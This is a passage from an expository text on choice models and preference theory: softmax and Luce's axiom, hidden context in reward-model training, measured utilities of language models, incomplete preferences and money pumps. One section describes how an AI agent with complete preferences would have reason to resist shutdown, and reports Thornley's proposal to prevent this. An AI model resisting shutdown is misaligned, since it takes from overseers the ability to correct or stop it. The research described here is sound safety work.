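Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula in 1952. Each option has a positive weight w, and the person picks x over y with probability w(x)/(w(x) + w(y)). The odds of picking x over y are w(x) to w(y), so multiplying the odds of x over y by the odds of y over z gives the odds of x over z. If someone picks tea over coffee 73% of the time and coffee over milk 73% of the time, both odds are 2.7 to 1. The odds of picking tea over milk should then be 7.3 to 1, which means picking tea 88% of the time. Thurstone's model with equal variances predicts 89%, and it would take thousands of choices to tell the two models apart.

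R. Duncan Luce extended the second formula to longer menus in 1959. His axiom says that the odds of choosing x rather than y are the same whatever else is on the menu. To derive the softmax from it, assume that every option has some chance of being picked, take any option z, and let w(x) be the odds of x against z. On a menu with x, y and z, the odds of x against y are w(x)/w(y). By the axiom, they are the same on every other menu that contains x and y. The probabilities on a menu S must add up to one, so the probability of choosing x is

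P(x from S) = w(x) / Σ w(y),

where the sum runs over the options in S. If we write v(x) for ln w(x), this becomes exp(v(x)) / Σ exp(v(y)), which is the softmax. Using a different option as z multiplies every weight by the same number and so adds a constant to v.

The axiom doesn't imply that v is proportional to the utilities u we would get from standard gambles. Someone may pick A over B as often as she picks B over C, which puts v(B) halfway between v(A) and v(C). If she dislikes risk, she may prefer B to an even chance of A or C. Setting v = αu is therefore a further assumption, which we can test by offering her lotteries.

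The softmax also has an interpretation like Thurstone's. Buchanan and Foster explain in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) that an agent's choices follow the softmax exactly if it adds independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest total. The Gumbel distribution has a skewed bell shape, and the scale of the noise is 1/α.

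### The red bus and the blue bus

Economists call Luce's condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. A standard example shows how it can fail. A commuter drives to work on half of all days and takes a red bus on the other half. The bus company then adds blue buses that differ only in colour, which she doesn't care about, so she takes red and blue buses equally often. The new buses give her no reason to drive less, so she will probably still drive half the time and take each colour a quarter of the time. The odds of the car against the red bus then rise to 2 to 1. Luce's condition requires them to stay at 1 to 1, which would give each of the three options a probability of 1/3.

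The softmax goes wrong here because it treats the noise for the two buses as independent, when rain or a late start affects both equally. Economists therefore often use models in which similar options share some of their noise.

Dividing an outcome into several versions caused a similar problem for preference distributions, and a reference distribution solved it. Fixed weights can't solve the commuter's problem, because the red bus needs the same weight as the car when it is the only bus, and half the car's weight when there are two buses.

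Despite its name, this condition is different from the independence axiom for lotteries. Luce's condition is about adding an option to the menu, while the independence axiom is about mixing the same third lottery into two options. The commuter may satisfy the independence axiom every morning, with a utility function that depends on the weather, and still violate Luce's condition over a year. A matching agent that scores each lottery by its KL divergence from a preferred distribution, and chooses by a softmax of those scores, satisfies Luce's condition but violates the independence axiom.

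Mixing two options with a third affects how often a softmax chooser picks the better one. With α = 1, agent 1 picks A over B 62% of the time. Suppose we offer it one lottery that gives A or C with equal probability, and another that gives B or C with equal probability. The difference in expected utility is now 0.25 instead of 0.5. Agent 1 still prefers the lottery with A, as the independence axiom requires, but picks it only 56% of the time.

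### What a frequency of 70% means

Suppose a survey offers people a choice between A and B, and 70% of the answers are A. Everyone may slightly prefer A and sometimes answer B by mistake. Or everyone may strongly prefer A but answer very carelessly. Or 70% of people may always prefer A and the rest B.

Asking everyone twice would help distinguish random choice from differing preferences. If each answer is an independent draw with a 70% chance of A, a person's two answers will agree 58% of the time. If people differ but have steady preferences, their answers will always agree. Mixing the same third lottery into both A and B would also help. When answers vary because utility functions vary, anyone who prefers A to B also prefers the mixture containing A to the one containing B, so the frequency stays at 70% instead of moving towards 50%.

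A developer or user can change how often a language model chooses each option by setting its temperature, a number that divides the model's scores for the next word before the softmax converts them to probabilities. If a model choosing between A and B answers A 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, the same scores give 60% at a temperature of 2 and 84% at a temperature of 0.5.

### Hidden context

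When developers train a reward model for a language model, they usually fit its scores to comparisons from many people using the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what these scores measure when people's choices depend on something the reward model doesn't receive as input, which they call hidden context. This may be who is choosing, which instructions they had, or the day of the week.

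In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, and most of its customers have high incomes. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for students with low incomes. Suppose that 80% of students have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 1.2. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so a response that mentions it gets a lower fitted score.

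Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if the data cover every pair of options equally often, the fitted scores rank options by their average win rate against all the options. A voting rule called the Borda count gives the same ranking. This happens because the best-fitting scores make each option's predicted average win rate equal its actual one. If the prediction were too low, raising the option's score would improve the fit. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so it also has a higher actual one.

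Hadfield-Menell's talk *Preference Learning in Alignment* illustrates how average win rates differ from expected utility, using options that are numbers between 0 and 1. In the paper's version, an option a below 0.8 always has utility a. An option a of 0.8 or more has utility 2a in half of all contexts and 0 in the other half. Every option a therefore has expected utility a, which makes 1 the best option by expected utility. We can work out the average win rates from these utilities.

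| Option | Expected utility | Average win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

The fitted score peaks just below 0.8, and option 1 scores no better than option 0.45. Half the time, option 1 beats every option below 0.8 by more than 1.2 units of utility, but each comparison records only which option won, not the margin.

The scores can rank options differently from their expected utilities, even if the majority prefers the option with the higher expected utility in every pair. Suppose 60% of people give A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.2 and 0, and the other 40% give them utilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.2. The average utilities are 0.6, 0.32 and 0.08. Most people prefer A to B and A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. But A wins 60% of its comparisons with the other two options and B wins 70%, so B gets the highest score. The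 fitted formula implies that B beats A 58% of the time, but the actual figure is only 40%. If we remove C from the data, A gets the highest score, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

People may also gain by misreporting their preferences. If everyone who likes A best claims to prefer C to B, B's win rate falls to 40% and A comes first.

The scores still rank options by expected utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option, and that distribution doesn't have an unusual shape. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons. When the hidden context is who is answering, this is the familiar problem of comparing different people's utilities. My averages for the students and the three options assumed a common unit of utility, which can't be determined from the comparisons.

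Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single number, because a wide distribution can indicate hidden context. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful of two responses and others chose the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness group and 77% for the harmlessness group, but only 53% when the data were combined. Wide distributions are a useful sign that something is missing, though careless answers could also cause them.

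### Measured utilities of language models

With a single language model, we can at least rule out differences between people. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of 23 language models, 18 with open weights and 5 proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B".

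Mazeika and colleagues used about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs to estimate a mean and a variance for each outcome, concentrating on pairs that looked close or involved outcomes with few comparisons. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and tested the results on other pairs. In a later version of the paper, they report that the fitted utilities for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, predicted the preferred outcome in 92% of these other pairs, compared with 50% for answers chosen at random.

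One measure of completeness is how consistently a model picks the same outcome from a pair. GPT-4o's more frequent choice made up 90% of its answers on average. Random answers would average 59% rather than 50%, because 20 tosses of a fair coin rarely split evenly. Larger models were more consistent. But this measures decisiveness, not completeness, because an agent that is indifferent between two outcomes satisfies completeness as well as one with a strong preference. A forced choice also can't show that an agent has no view, since the agent has to answer anyway.

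Mazeika and colleagues tested transitivity more directly by looking for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random between the options in each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%.

They tested expected utility by including lotteries among the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller for models that did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with a correlation of −0.87. Models with higher MMLU scores also had smaller gaps when they had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with the result of an election, but the correlation was weaker, at −0.68. So for more capable models, the scale we get from choice frequencies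 is closer to the one we would get from gambles, but the two don't fully agree.

To compare models, Mazeika and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the models' lists of 500 utilities, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. More capable models had more similar utilities. The average spread in utilities between a model and its four nearest neighbours in exam score fell as the scores rose, with a correlation of −0.98. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models converge because they learn from much the same text. Part of the effect may arise because weaker models answer more randomly. The resulting errors in the estimated utilities would make two weak models look different even if their underlying preferences were the same.

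They also asked a language model to play various American politicians and correlated the resulting utilities. The correlation was 0.98 between Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 between Sanders and Donald Trump.

The correlation between two agents' utilities doesn't depend on the zero or unit of either agent's scale, but it does depend on which outcomes are listed. For agents 1 and 2 in the running example, the correlation is 0.5. If we add an outcome D so bad that each agent is indifferent between its worst original outcome and an even chance of A or D, the correlation rises to 0.89. Including an outcome that nearly every agent considers far worse than the others, such as an asteroid impact, will therefore make most agents look alike.

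### What survives a change in the question

Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions in seven languages, with typing errors, different phrasing and different option labels, and in the middle of long software-engineering tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated with the originals. Correlations also stayed above 0.99 when the temperature changed. Multiplying all of a model's utilities by the same positive number doesn't affect the correlation, so these checks show that the pattern of utilities was stable, but not that the model was equally decisive each time.

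The order of the options matters more. GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first. When the amount was $10,000 or $1,000, it chose the same outcome in either order. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" indicates indifference, and they average the two orders, which gives each option 50% in such cases. Averaging made the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices.

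Averaging the choice rates from both orders doesn't always recover the preference. Suppose a model would choose x 70% of the time if it had no position bias, and that its bias adds 2 to the log odds of whichever option comes first. It then picks x 95% of the time when x is first and 24% of the time when x is second. The average is 59%, so the preference looks weaker than it is. Averaging the log odds instead, then converting back to a probability, gives 70%.

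Buchanan and Foster found a similar pattern when they asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models almost always ranked investments consistently and preferred higher returns and lower risk. The strength of their preferences was less stable than their rankings. Moving an investment to another position could change the value a model gave it, and adding a third, clearly worse investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

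These models break Luce's condition even though they choose their words by a softmax. The softmax keeps the odds between two answers fixed only while their scores stay the same. Adding an option to the menu changes the prompt, so the model computes new scores for every answer.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, are more sceptical. They gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often shifted the models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries. They also report that high-level findings of Mazeika and colleagues don't replicate when indifference is an allowed answer.

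These results are less contradictory than they look. A model will prefer a fall in poverty to an asteroid impact under nearly any wording, and such large differences dominate a correlation over 500 varied outcomes. Survey questions about opinions often involve options that are much closer in preference. A model may also reliably pick one country's citizens over another's 60% of the time, yet choose indifference when that is an option. Mazeika and colleagues are right that a forced choice can reveal such a tendency, but Khan and colleagues give a good reason not to call it a firm value.

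In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) replicated the measurements on seven newer models. They used four sets of outcomes (religions, animal species, countries and government policies) and fitted utilities to each set separately. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, and at least 89% for every model on every set.

They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Other models compared the quality of work done for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes 8,400 times, without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, the work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better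 than chance.

The models could have done better work, since just urging them to try hard produced the better piece 77% of the time. Their work got worse when success would fund something harmful, so the text about consequences did have an effect in some cases. The measured utilities predict what a model will say when asked to choose, but these results are good evidence that the utilities don't measure how much the model will do to bring an outcome about. Mazeika and colleagues did find that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, but answering those questions still only involves saying which outcome is best.

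### Noise and the unit of utility

Even perfectly stable frequencies would not determine the unit of utility. As in the exponential rule, multiplying every utility by 8 has the same effect as multiplying α by 8, which here means dividing the size of the noise by 8. Estimating a separate variance for each outcome, as Thurstone's model does, doesn't determine the unit either, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities the same.

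If we used the noise as a common unit, so that picking A over B 73% of the time always counted as a utility difference of 1, agents with less noise would appear to care more, even with the same utilities. An agent with agent 1's utilities and noise of size 1/8 picks A over B 98% of the time, and would appear to care eight times as much as the same agent with noise of size 1. Someone who answers carelessly would appear to have weak preferences about everything.

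Knowing a language model's temperature doesn't solve this either. Buchanan and Foster could read some models' scores directly, but they allow for an unknown factor that converts utility into scores, and only the ratio of this factor to the temperature affects choice. Further training could make every score more extreme without changing which gambles the model prefers.

The point at which an agent is indifferent is easier to compare, because an agent at that point picks each option 50% of the time at any level of noise. For example, if one investment returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%, an agent that values an investment at its average return minus k times its variance is indifferent between them when k is 2.33. If one model picks the first investment more than half the time and another model picks the second more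 than half the time, we can infer that the first model has the higher k, meaning it is more risk-averse, however noisy each model is. All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster studied were risk-averse, and the degree varied between developers.

Exchange rates have the same advantage, because they don't depend on the unit of utility and so can be compared between models. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to each model's utility for saving different numbers of lives, and estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But a large exchange rate can reflect a weak preference. Suppose saving ten times as many lives adds only 0.5 to a model's utility, and saving a life in one country has 0.5 more utility than saving one in another. The exchange rate is then ten to one, but with a variance of 1 for each outcome, the model would choose the favoured country only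 64% of the time when the number of lives was the same in both.

Comparisons between models also assume that the models understand the outcomes the same way. Mazeika and colleagues point out that their questions don't specify what the world is otherwise like. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may give a low utility to learning of a cure, even if it wants people to be free of cancer as much as other models do.

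## Incomplete preferences and failures of independence

Like a forced choice, a preference distribution always produces a comparison. The agent prefers B to C if B has a higher probability, and is indifferent if their probabilities are equal. Lotteries can be compared in the same way by their average log probabilities. So a single distribution can't represent an agent that neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Ranking lotteries by an average also commits the agent to the independence axiom.

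### Gaps that a small improvement does not close

Suppose a woman can have either her grandmother's piano or her grandmother's favourite painting, and she prefers neither. If she found them equally good, she would prefer the piano with £50 added to the painting, because the piano with £50 is better than the piano alone. But she may still have no preference, in which case she was not indifferent between the piano and the painting. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and her lack of a ranking a preferential gap.

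One reply is that she does have a preference but hasn't yet worked it out. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. On this view, completeness doesn't require her to have already made every comparison. But people can know a great deal about two options, compare them at length and still not rank them. According to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" whether it was appropriate to treat the completeness axiom as valid.

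Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal a gap. They conclude that a gap need not make rational choice impossible, and that the woman's answers may be a problem only if her preferences are complete. In that case she would find the painting exactly as good as the piano, with or without the £50, which contradicts transitivity.

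### Paying to keep the piano

The usual argument against gaps is that they can cost money. Suppose the woman starts with the piano. She may agree to swap it for the painting and then pay £1 to swap back, since she has no preference in either case. She ends up with the piano and £1 less. But she could have refused either swap, so her preferences didn't force her to lose anything.

Gustafsson describes a longer sequence of offers that is meant to force her:

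1. She can pay £1 and keep the piano.
2. If she refuses, she can pay £2 and keep the piano.
3. If she refuses again, she can have the painting for nothing.
4. If she refuses that too, she must choose between the piano for nothing and the painting for £1.

The argument works backwards, on the assumption that she should avoid a risk of something worse when she has no prospect of something better. At the last stage she might pick either option. If she refuses the third offer, she might therefore pay £1 for a painting she could have had free, and she can't get anything she prefers to the free painting. So she should accept the third offer. This means that at the second stage she is choosing between the piano for £2 and the free painting, and she might pick either. If she refuses the first offer, she might therefore pay £2 instead of £1, again with no prospect of anything she prefers. So she accepts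 the first offer and pays £1, although she could have refused three times and kept the piano for nothing.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they need substantive assumptions that may be false. This argument assumes that her earlier choices don't matter at the last stage. If she remembers that she turned down the free painting, she can decline to pay £1 for it, so she has no reason to fear refusing the earlier offers.

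Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this idea into a general rule. The agent considers the plans acceptable to it now and picks any that was not previously worse than another of them. The woman's acceptable plans end with the free piano or the free painting, and she can carry out either. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never chooses a plan when it strictly prefers another available plan, and extends the result to choices under uncertainty.

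John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents* that avoiding such losses leads to maximising a utility function. Thornley replied that they had considered only one policy, which rejects a trade if any of the agent's utility functions ranks the new option below the current one. Under that policy, the woman would refuse to swap the piano for the painting even if she knew she could then swap the painting for the piano and £50. If she plans both swaps, she gets the £50 and keeps the gap in her preferences.

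Petersen compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay and water. Once the mule sets off towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred water from the start. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to let past events affect one's preferences between options. That seems too strict when remembering a past refusal saves the agent money, but the money pump shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences needs to plan ahead or keep track of what it has turned down.

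### Requiring every utility function to agree

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, kept a single utility function but weakened the conditions it must satisfy. If the agent prefers L to M, L must have the higher expected utility, and if the agent is indifferent, their expected utilities must be equal. If the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent, their expected utilities can still be compared, but the result doesn't reflect a preference. In a correction, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the paper's theorems was false as stated, though it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

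We can't recover the agent's gaps from Aumann's function. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, solve this problem by using a set U of utility functions, with

L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every u in U.

They prove that such a set exists if and only if the agent's preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity. With finitely many outcomes, the reason is geometric. Independence means that the agent's preference between two lotteries depends only on the differences between their probabilities. The differences for which the agent considers the first lottery no worse than the second form a cone, because adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another. Continuity makes this cone closed, so it contains exactly the points on the correct side of every plane in some collection. Each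 plane corresponds to a utility function.

Dubra and his colleagues mention that this can be used for groups, with one utility function for each member. Suppose agents 1 and 2 from the running example form a household, agent 4, which prefers one option to another only if at least one member does and neither has the opposite preference. It prefers A to B and A to C, but has a gap between B and C. The next table compares B with three other options.

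| Option | Expected utility for agent 1 | Expected utility for agent 2 | Agent 4's comparison with B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | Gap |
| 10% chance of A, otherwise C | 0.1 | 0.55 | Gap |
| 50% chance of A, otherwise C | 0.5 | 0.75 | Better than B |

The gap survives any improvement to C that gives less than an even chance of A.

We can replace each utility function with a preference distribution using the exponential rule. With α = 1, agent 4's set contains (0.506, 0.307, 0.186) and (0.506, 0.186, 0.307), and the agent finds L at least as good as M if L's cross-entropy with each distribution is no higher than M's. Combining the two distributions in an equal logarithmic pool would instead give (0.514, 0.243, 0.243), which represents one of Aumann's utility functions for agent 4. The pool loses the household's disagreement about B and C, which the set keeps.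 The pool makes B and C equally good, so adding even a 1% chance of A to C would make C better than B.

### Distances between sets

Measuring the distance between agents is harder when an agent has more than one distribution. We could use the distance between the nearest pair of distributions, one from each agent, or between the farthest pair. The table gives both distances in total variation, with α = 1.

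| | Nearest pair | Farthest pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents 4 and 1 | 0 | 0.121 |
| Agents 4 and 3 | 0.133 | 0.254 |
| Agent 4 and an exact copy | 0 | 0.121 |

A nearest distance of zero means that the sets overlap, so some utility function respects both agents' preferences. Someone could act on that function for both agents without going against either. But the agents need not be alike, since agent 4 has a nearest distance of zero from both agent 1 and agent 2, who disagree with each other. The farthest distance shows how much two agents could differ if we filled the gaps in their preferences in the least favourable way, but it is greater than zero even between agent 4 and its own copy.

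The Hausdorff distance, a standard measure in geometry, avoids both problems. For every distribution in either set, we measure the distance to the nearest distribution in the other set, then take the largest of these distances. The result is 0 for agent 4 and its copy, 0.121 for agents 4 and 1, and 0.254 for agents 4 and 3.

All these distances depend on which set we use, and Dubra and colleagues show that many sets represent the same preferences. We can add to a set any weighted sum of its utility functions, with weights that are zero or positive, plus any constant, without changing the preferences it represents. For distributions, this means we can add logarithmic pools of the members at any α, and even the uniform distribution, which corresponds to giving every function a weight of zero. If we added the uniform distribution to every agent's set, the nearest distance between any two agents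 would be zero, even if their preferences were exactly opposed. Scaling every function to run from 0 to 1 and using the same α prevents this, but it is the same convention we needed for agents with complete preferences.

Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, compare preferences without using utilities. For each menu, they find the options to which the agent prefers nothing else on the menu. The distance between two agents is the number of options that qualify for one but not the other, summed over all menus. Agents 1 and 4 differ only on the menu of B and C, where agent 1 would choose B and agent 4 might choose either, so their distance is 1. The distance between agents 1 and 2 is 2, which puts the household halfway between its members. The distance between agents 1 and 3 is 4, because they choose different options both from the menu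 of A and B and from the menu of all three outcomes.

This measure can't always distinguish indifference from an inability to compare. In the extreme case, which Nishimura and Ok point out, it gives a distance of zero between an agent that is indifferent among all options and one that can't compare any of them. It also can't distinguish agent 4 from an agent that ranks A first and is indifferent between B and C. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) uses the measure to find the complete preferences closest to incomplete ones. For agent 4 and these three outcomes, the agent indifferent between B and C would be a perfect match. Adding the lottery with a 10% chance of A to the menus would reveal the difference, because the agent indifferent between B and C would always choose the lottery over B.

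### Gaps in artificial agents

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the common assumption that a single utility or reward function can represent what a person wants. They argue that people may hold values that can't be traded off against each other, and that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. They think learning a reward function works mainly for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs. Their alternatives include utilities that are vectors or intervals, and CP-nets, diagrams that record preferences about one feature of an outcome while the others stay fixed.

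Vectors with one number for each utility function work like the sets above, but intervals lose information. For agent 4, the expected utility of C ranges from 0 to 0.5, depending on the member, while that of a 10% chance of A and otherwise C ranges from 0.1 to 0.55. The ranges overlap, so they don't show that the second option has the higher expected utility under both members. *On representation of preferences à la Debreu* (Castagnoli, De Donno and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar rule, under which an option is preferred if its worst case is at least as good as the other's best case. The paper gives an example in which the rule misses a preference that the agent has.

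Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* considers both leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked and using a probability distribution over complete rankings. Suppose three moral principles require x to be better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. Every complete ranking breaks at least one principle, so the probabilities of breaking each one add up to at least 1, and at least one of these probabilities is 1/3 or more. Eckersley proves that for a cycle of n principles, the bound is 1/n. If we leave pairs unranked instead, we must do so for at least two of the three pairs to avoid breaking any principle.

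With a distribution over rankings, an agent can, for example, choose the option most likely to be best if it leads by a wide enough margin, and otherwise ask a person. The distribution can also reproduce agent 4's gap. If agent 1's ranking of lotteries and agent 2's each have probability 0.5, B is better than C with probability 0.5, and a small improvement to C doesn't change this. The probabilities make sense as uncertainty about which ranking is correct, but if the agent is simply torn between rankings, it is hard to see what would make 0.5 right and 0.6 wrong.

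In 2023, Thornley proposed using gaps in preferences to build AI agents that don't resist shutdown, and developed the idea further in 2025. An agent with complete preferences would rarely be exactly indifferent about when it was shut down, and a small advantage to running for longer would give it a reason to resist. Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between trajectories (whole histories up to shutdown) of the same length. Such an agent might prefer to earn its user more money in a given time, but it would have no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, however much money each earned.

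Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have a short trajectory, earning $10, or a long one, earning $20. It can spend $1 to reduce the chance of the short trajectory to 10%. An agent that maximises expected earnings would do so, because this raises them from $15 to $18. Thornley's agent wouldn't, because it would earn $1 less at either length. Thornley and several colleagues trained simple agents to behave this way by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length.

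This agent also violates independence, so no set of utility functions can represent it. It has no preference between a short trajectory earning $11 and a long one earning $20. If we mix each of these, half and half, with a lottery that gives equal chances of a short trajectory earning $10 and a long one earning $20, the first mixture earns more on average when the trajectory is short ($10.67 instead of $10) and the same when it is long. The agent therefore prefers the first mixture, although it had no preference between the original two options.

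### Apples, oranges and independence

Even without shutdown, gaps can cast doubt on the independence axiom. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes someone who wants more apples and more oranges but can't always trade one off against the other. She has a gap between keeping what she has and giving up two oranges for four apples, and likewise for giving up two apples for four oranges. A coin toss between these trades would on average gain her one of each. If we represent her with two utility functions, one counting apples and the other oranges, both assign the coin toss higher expected utility than keeping what she has, so she should prefer the coin toss.

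But she will end up with only one of the trades, and she prefers neither of them to keeping what she has. Lederman proposes a principle called Negative Dominance, under which someone can prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. When preferences are complete, Negative Dominance follows from ordinary assumptions. Lederman proves that it conflicts with independence if preferences have enough gaps of this kind, and develops a consistent theory without independence.

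The principle is attractive for a single toss, but less so if she expects many. After 100 tosses, the chance that she would have fewer apples or fewer oranges than she started with is less than one in 1,000. She would prefer nearly every likely result to keeping what she has, but an agent that refused each toss separately would forgo these results.

### The Allais choices

People also violate independence when they can easily rank the outcomes. The best-known example, from the economist Maurice Allais, involves two choices, which we can describe using a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

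| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice: safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice: risky option | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice: safer option | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice: riskier option | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice but the riskier option in the second, where they have little chance of winning anyway. But in both choices, the two options differ only on the first 11 tickets, and in the same way. The other 89 tickets are the shared third lottery in the independence axiom, so they should not affect which option someone prefers.

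Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. The first preference requires

u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀, or 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

The second requires

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, or 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

These contradict each other whatever the utilities are, so no exponentiated utility function can fit both choices. In terms of a preference distribution P, the first choice requires P($1 million)¹¹ to be greater than P($5 million)¹⁰ × P(nothing), and the second requires it to be smaller. Changing α raises both sides to the same power, so the contradiction remains.

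A matching agent, which violates independence by valuing entropy, can't make both of these choices either. In the first choice, the risky option has more entropy than the certain $1 million (0.380 compared with zero). In the second, the riskier option has slightly less entropy than the safer one (0.325 compared with 0.347). Valuing entropy therefore pushes the agent away from the popular option both times.

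One defence of expected utility is that the outcomes are described incompletely. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may feel much worse than getting nothing when that was likely all along. If we count these as different outcomes, we can give them different utilities, and the contradiction disappears. This is reasonable if the person cares about regret, but if we redescribe outcomes whenever someone violates independence, the axiom no longer rules anything out.

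Another approach, cautious expected utility, leaves the outcomes unchanged and uses a set of utility functions. The agent works out a lottery's certainty equivalent under each function and values the lottery at the lowest. For example, the set might contain two functions. One is the square root of the amount. The other rises linearly from 0 at $0 to 0.95 at $1 million, then linearly to 1 at $5 million.

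| | Square root | Two straight lines | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice: safe option | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| First choice: risky option | $1,240,000 | $995,000 | $995,000 |
| Second choice: safer option | $12,100 | $110,000 | $12,100 |
| Second choice: riskier option | $50,000 | $105,000 | $50,000 |

The agent makes the popular choice both times. Its preferences are complete, because every lottery gets one value, but they satisfy only a weaker form of independence. If a lottery is at least as good as a sure amount, it must still be at least as good after we mix both with the same third lottery. An agent that required both functions to agree could not rank the options in either choice. So two agents can share a set of utility functions and still have different preferences, even though the distance between their sets is zero.

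### Putting a divergence into the value of an option

Independence can also fail when the agent doesn't trust its own probabilities. In 2006, the economists Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini gave axioms for what they called variational preferences. The agent chooses between acts, whose results depend on the state of the world, and values an act f at

V(f) = min over p of [Σ p(s)·u(f(s)) + c(p)].

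Here p is a probability distribution over states, u(f(s)) is the utility of what f gives in state s, and c(p) is a penalty that is larger for distributions the agent takes less seriously. The agent evaluates the act f as though an opponent chose p to lower f's expected utility, but incurred a larger penalty for choosing a less plausible p.

In multiplier preferences, a special case that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced into economics, the penalty is θ·KL(p‖q), where q is the agent's best guess and θ is a positive number. The minimum then has a simple form:

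V(f) = −θ ln Σ q(s)·exp(−u(f(s))/θ).

The opponent's best choice of p is proportional to q(s)·exp(−u(f(s))/θ). This is the exponential rule with a reference distribution and a minus sign, so it gives extra weight to states where the agent's utility is low. The divergence here measures how far the probabilities the agent worries about are from its best guess. For a matching agent, it measures how far a lottery is from the agent's goal, and the agent dislikes lotteries that diverge from that goal.

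Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and the agent's best guess is that each colour is equally likely. Winning a bet has utility 1, losing has utility 0, and θ = 1. A bet on red is then worth −ln(0.5e⁻¹ + 0.5) = 0.38. The worst-case distribution gives red a probability of 0.27, so the bet's expected utility under it is 0.27, and the penalty adds 0.11. A bet on black is also worth 0.38. But if the agent can toss a fair coin after the draw to decide which colour it has bet on, it has a 50% chance of winning whatever the ball is, so the combination is worth 0.5, whereas independence would make it only as good as either bet.

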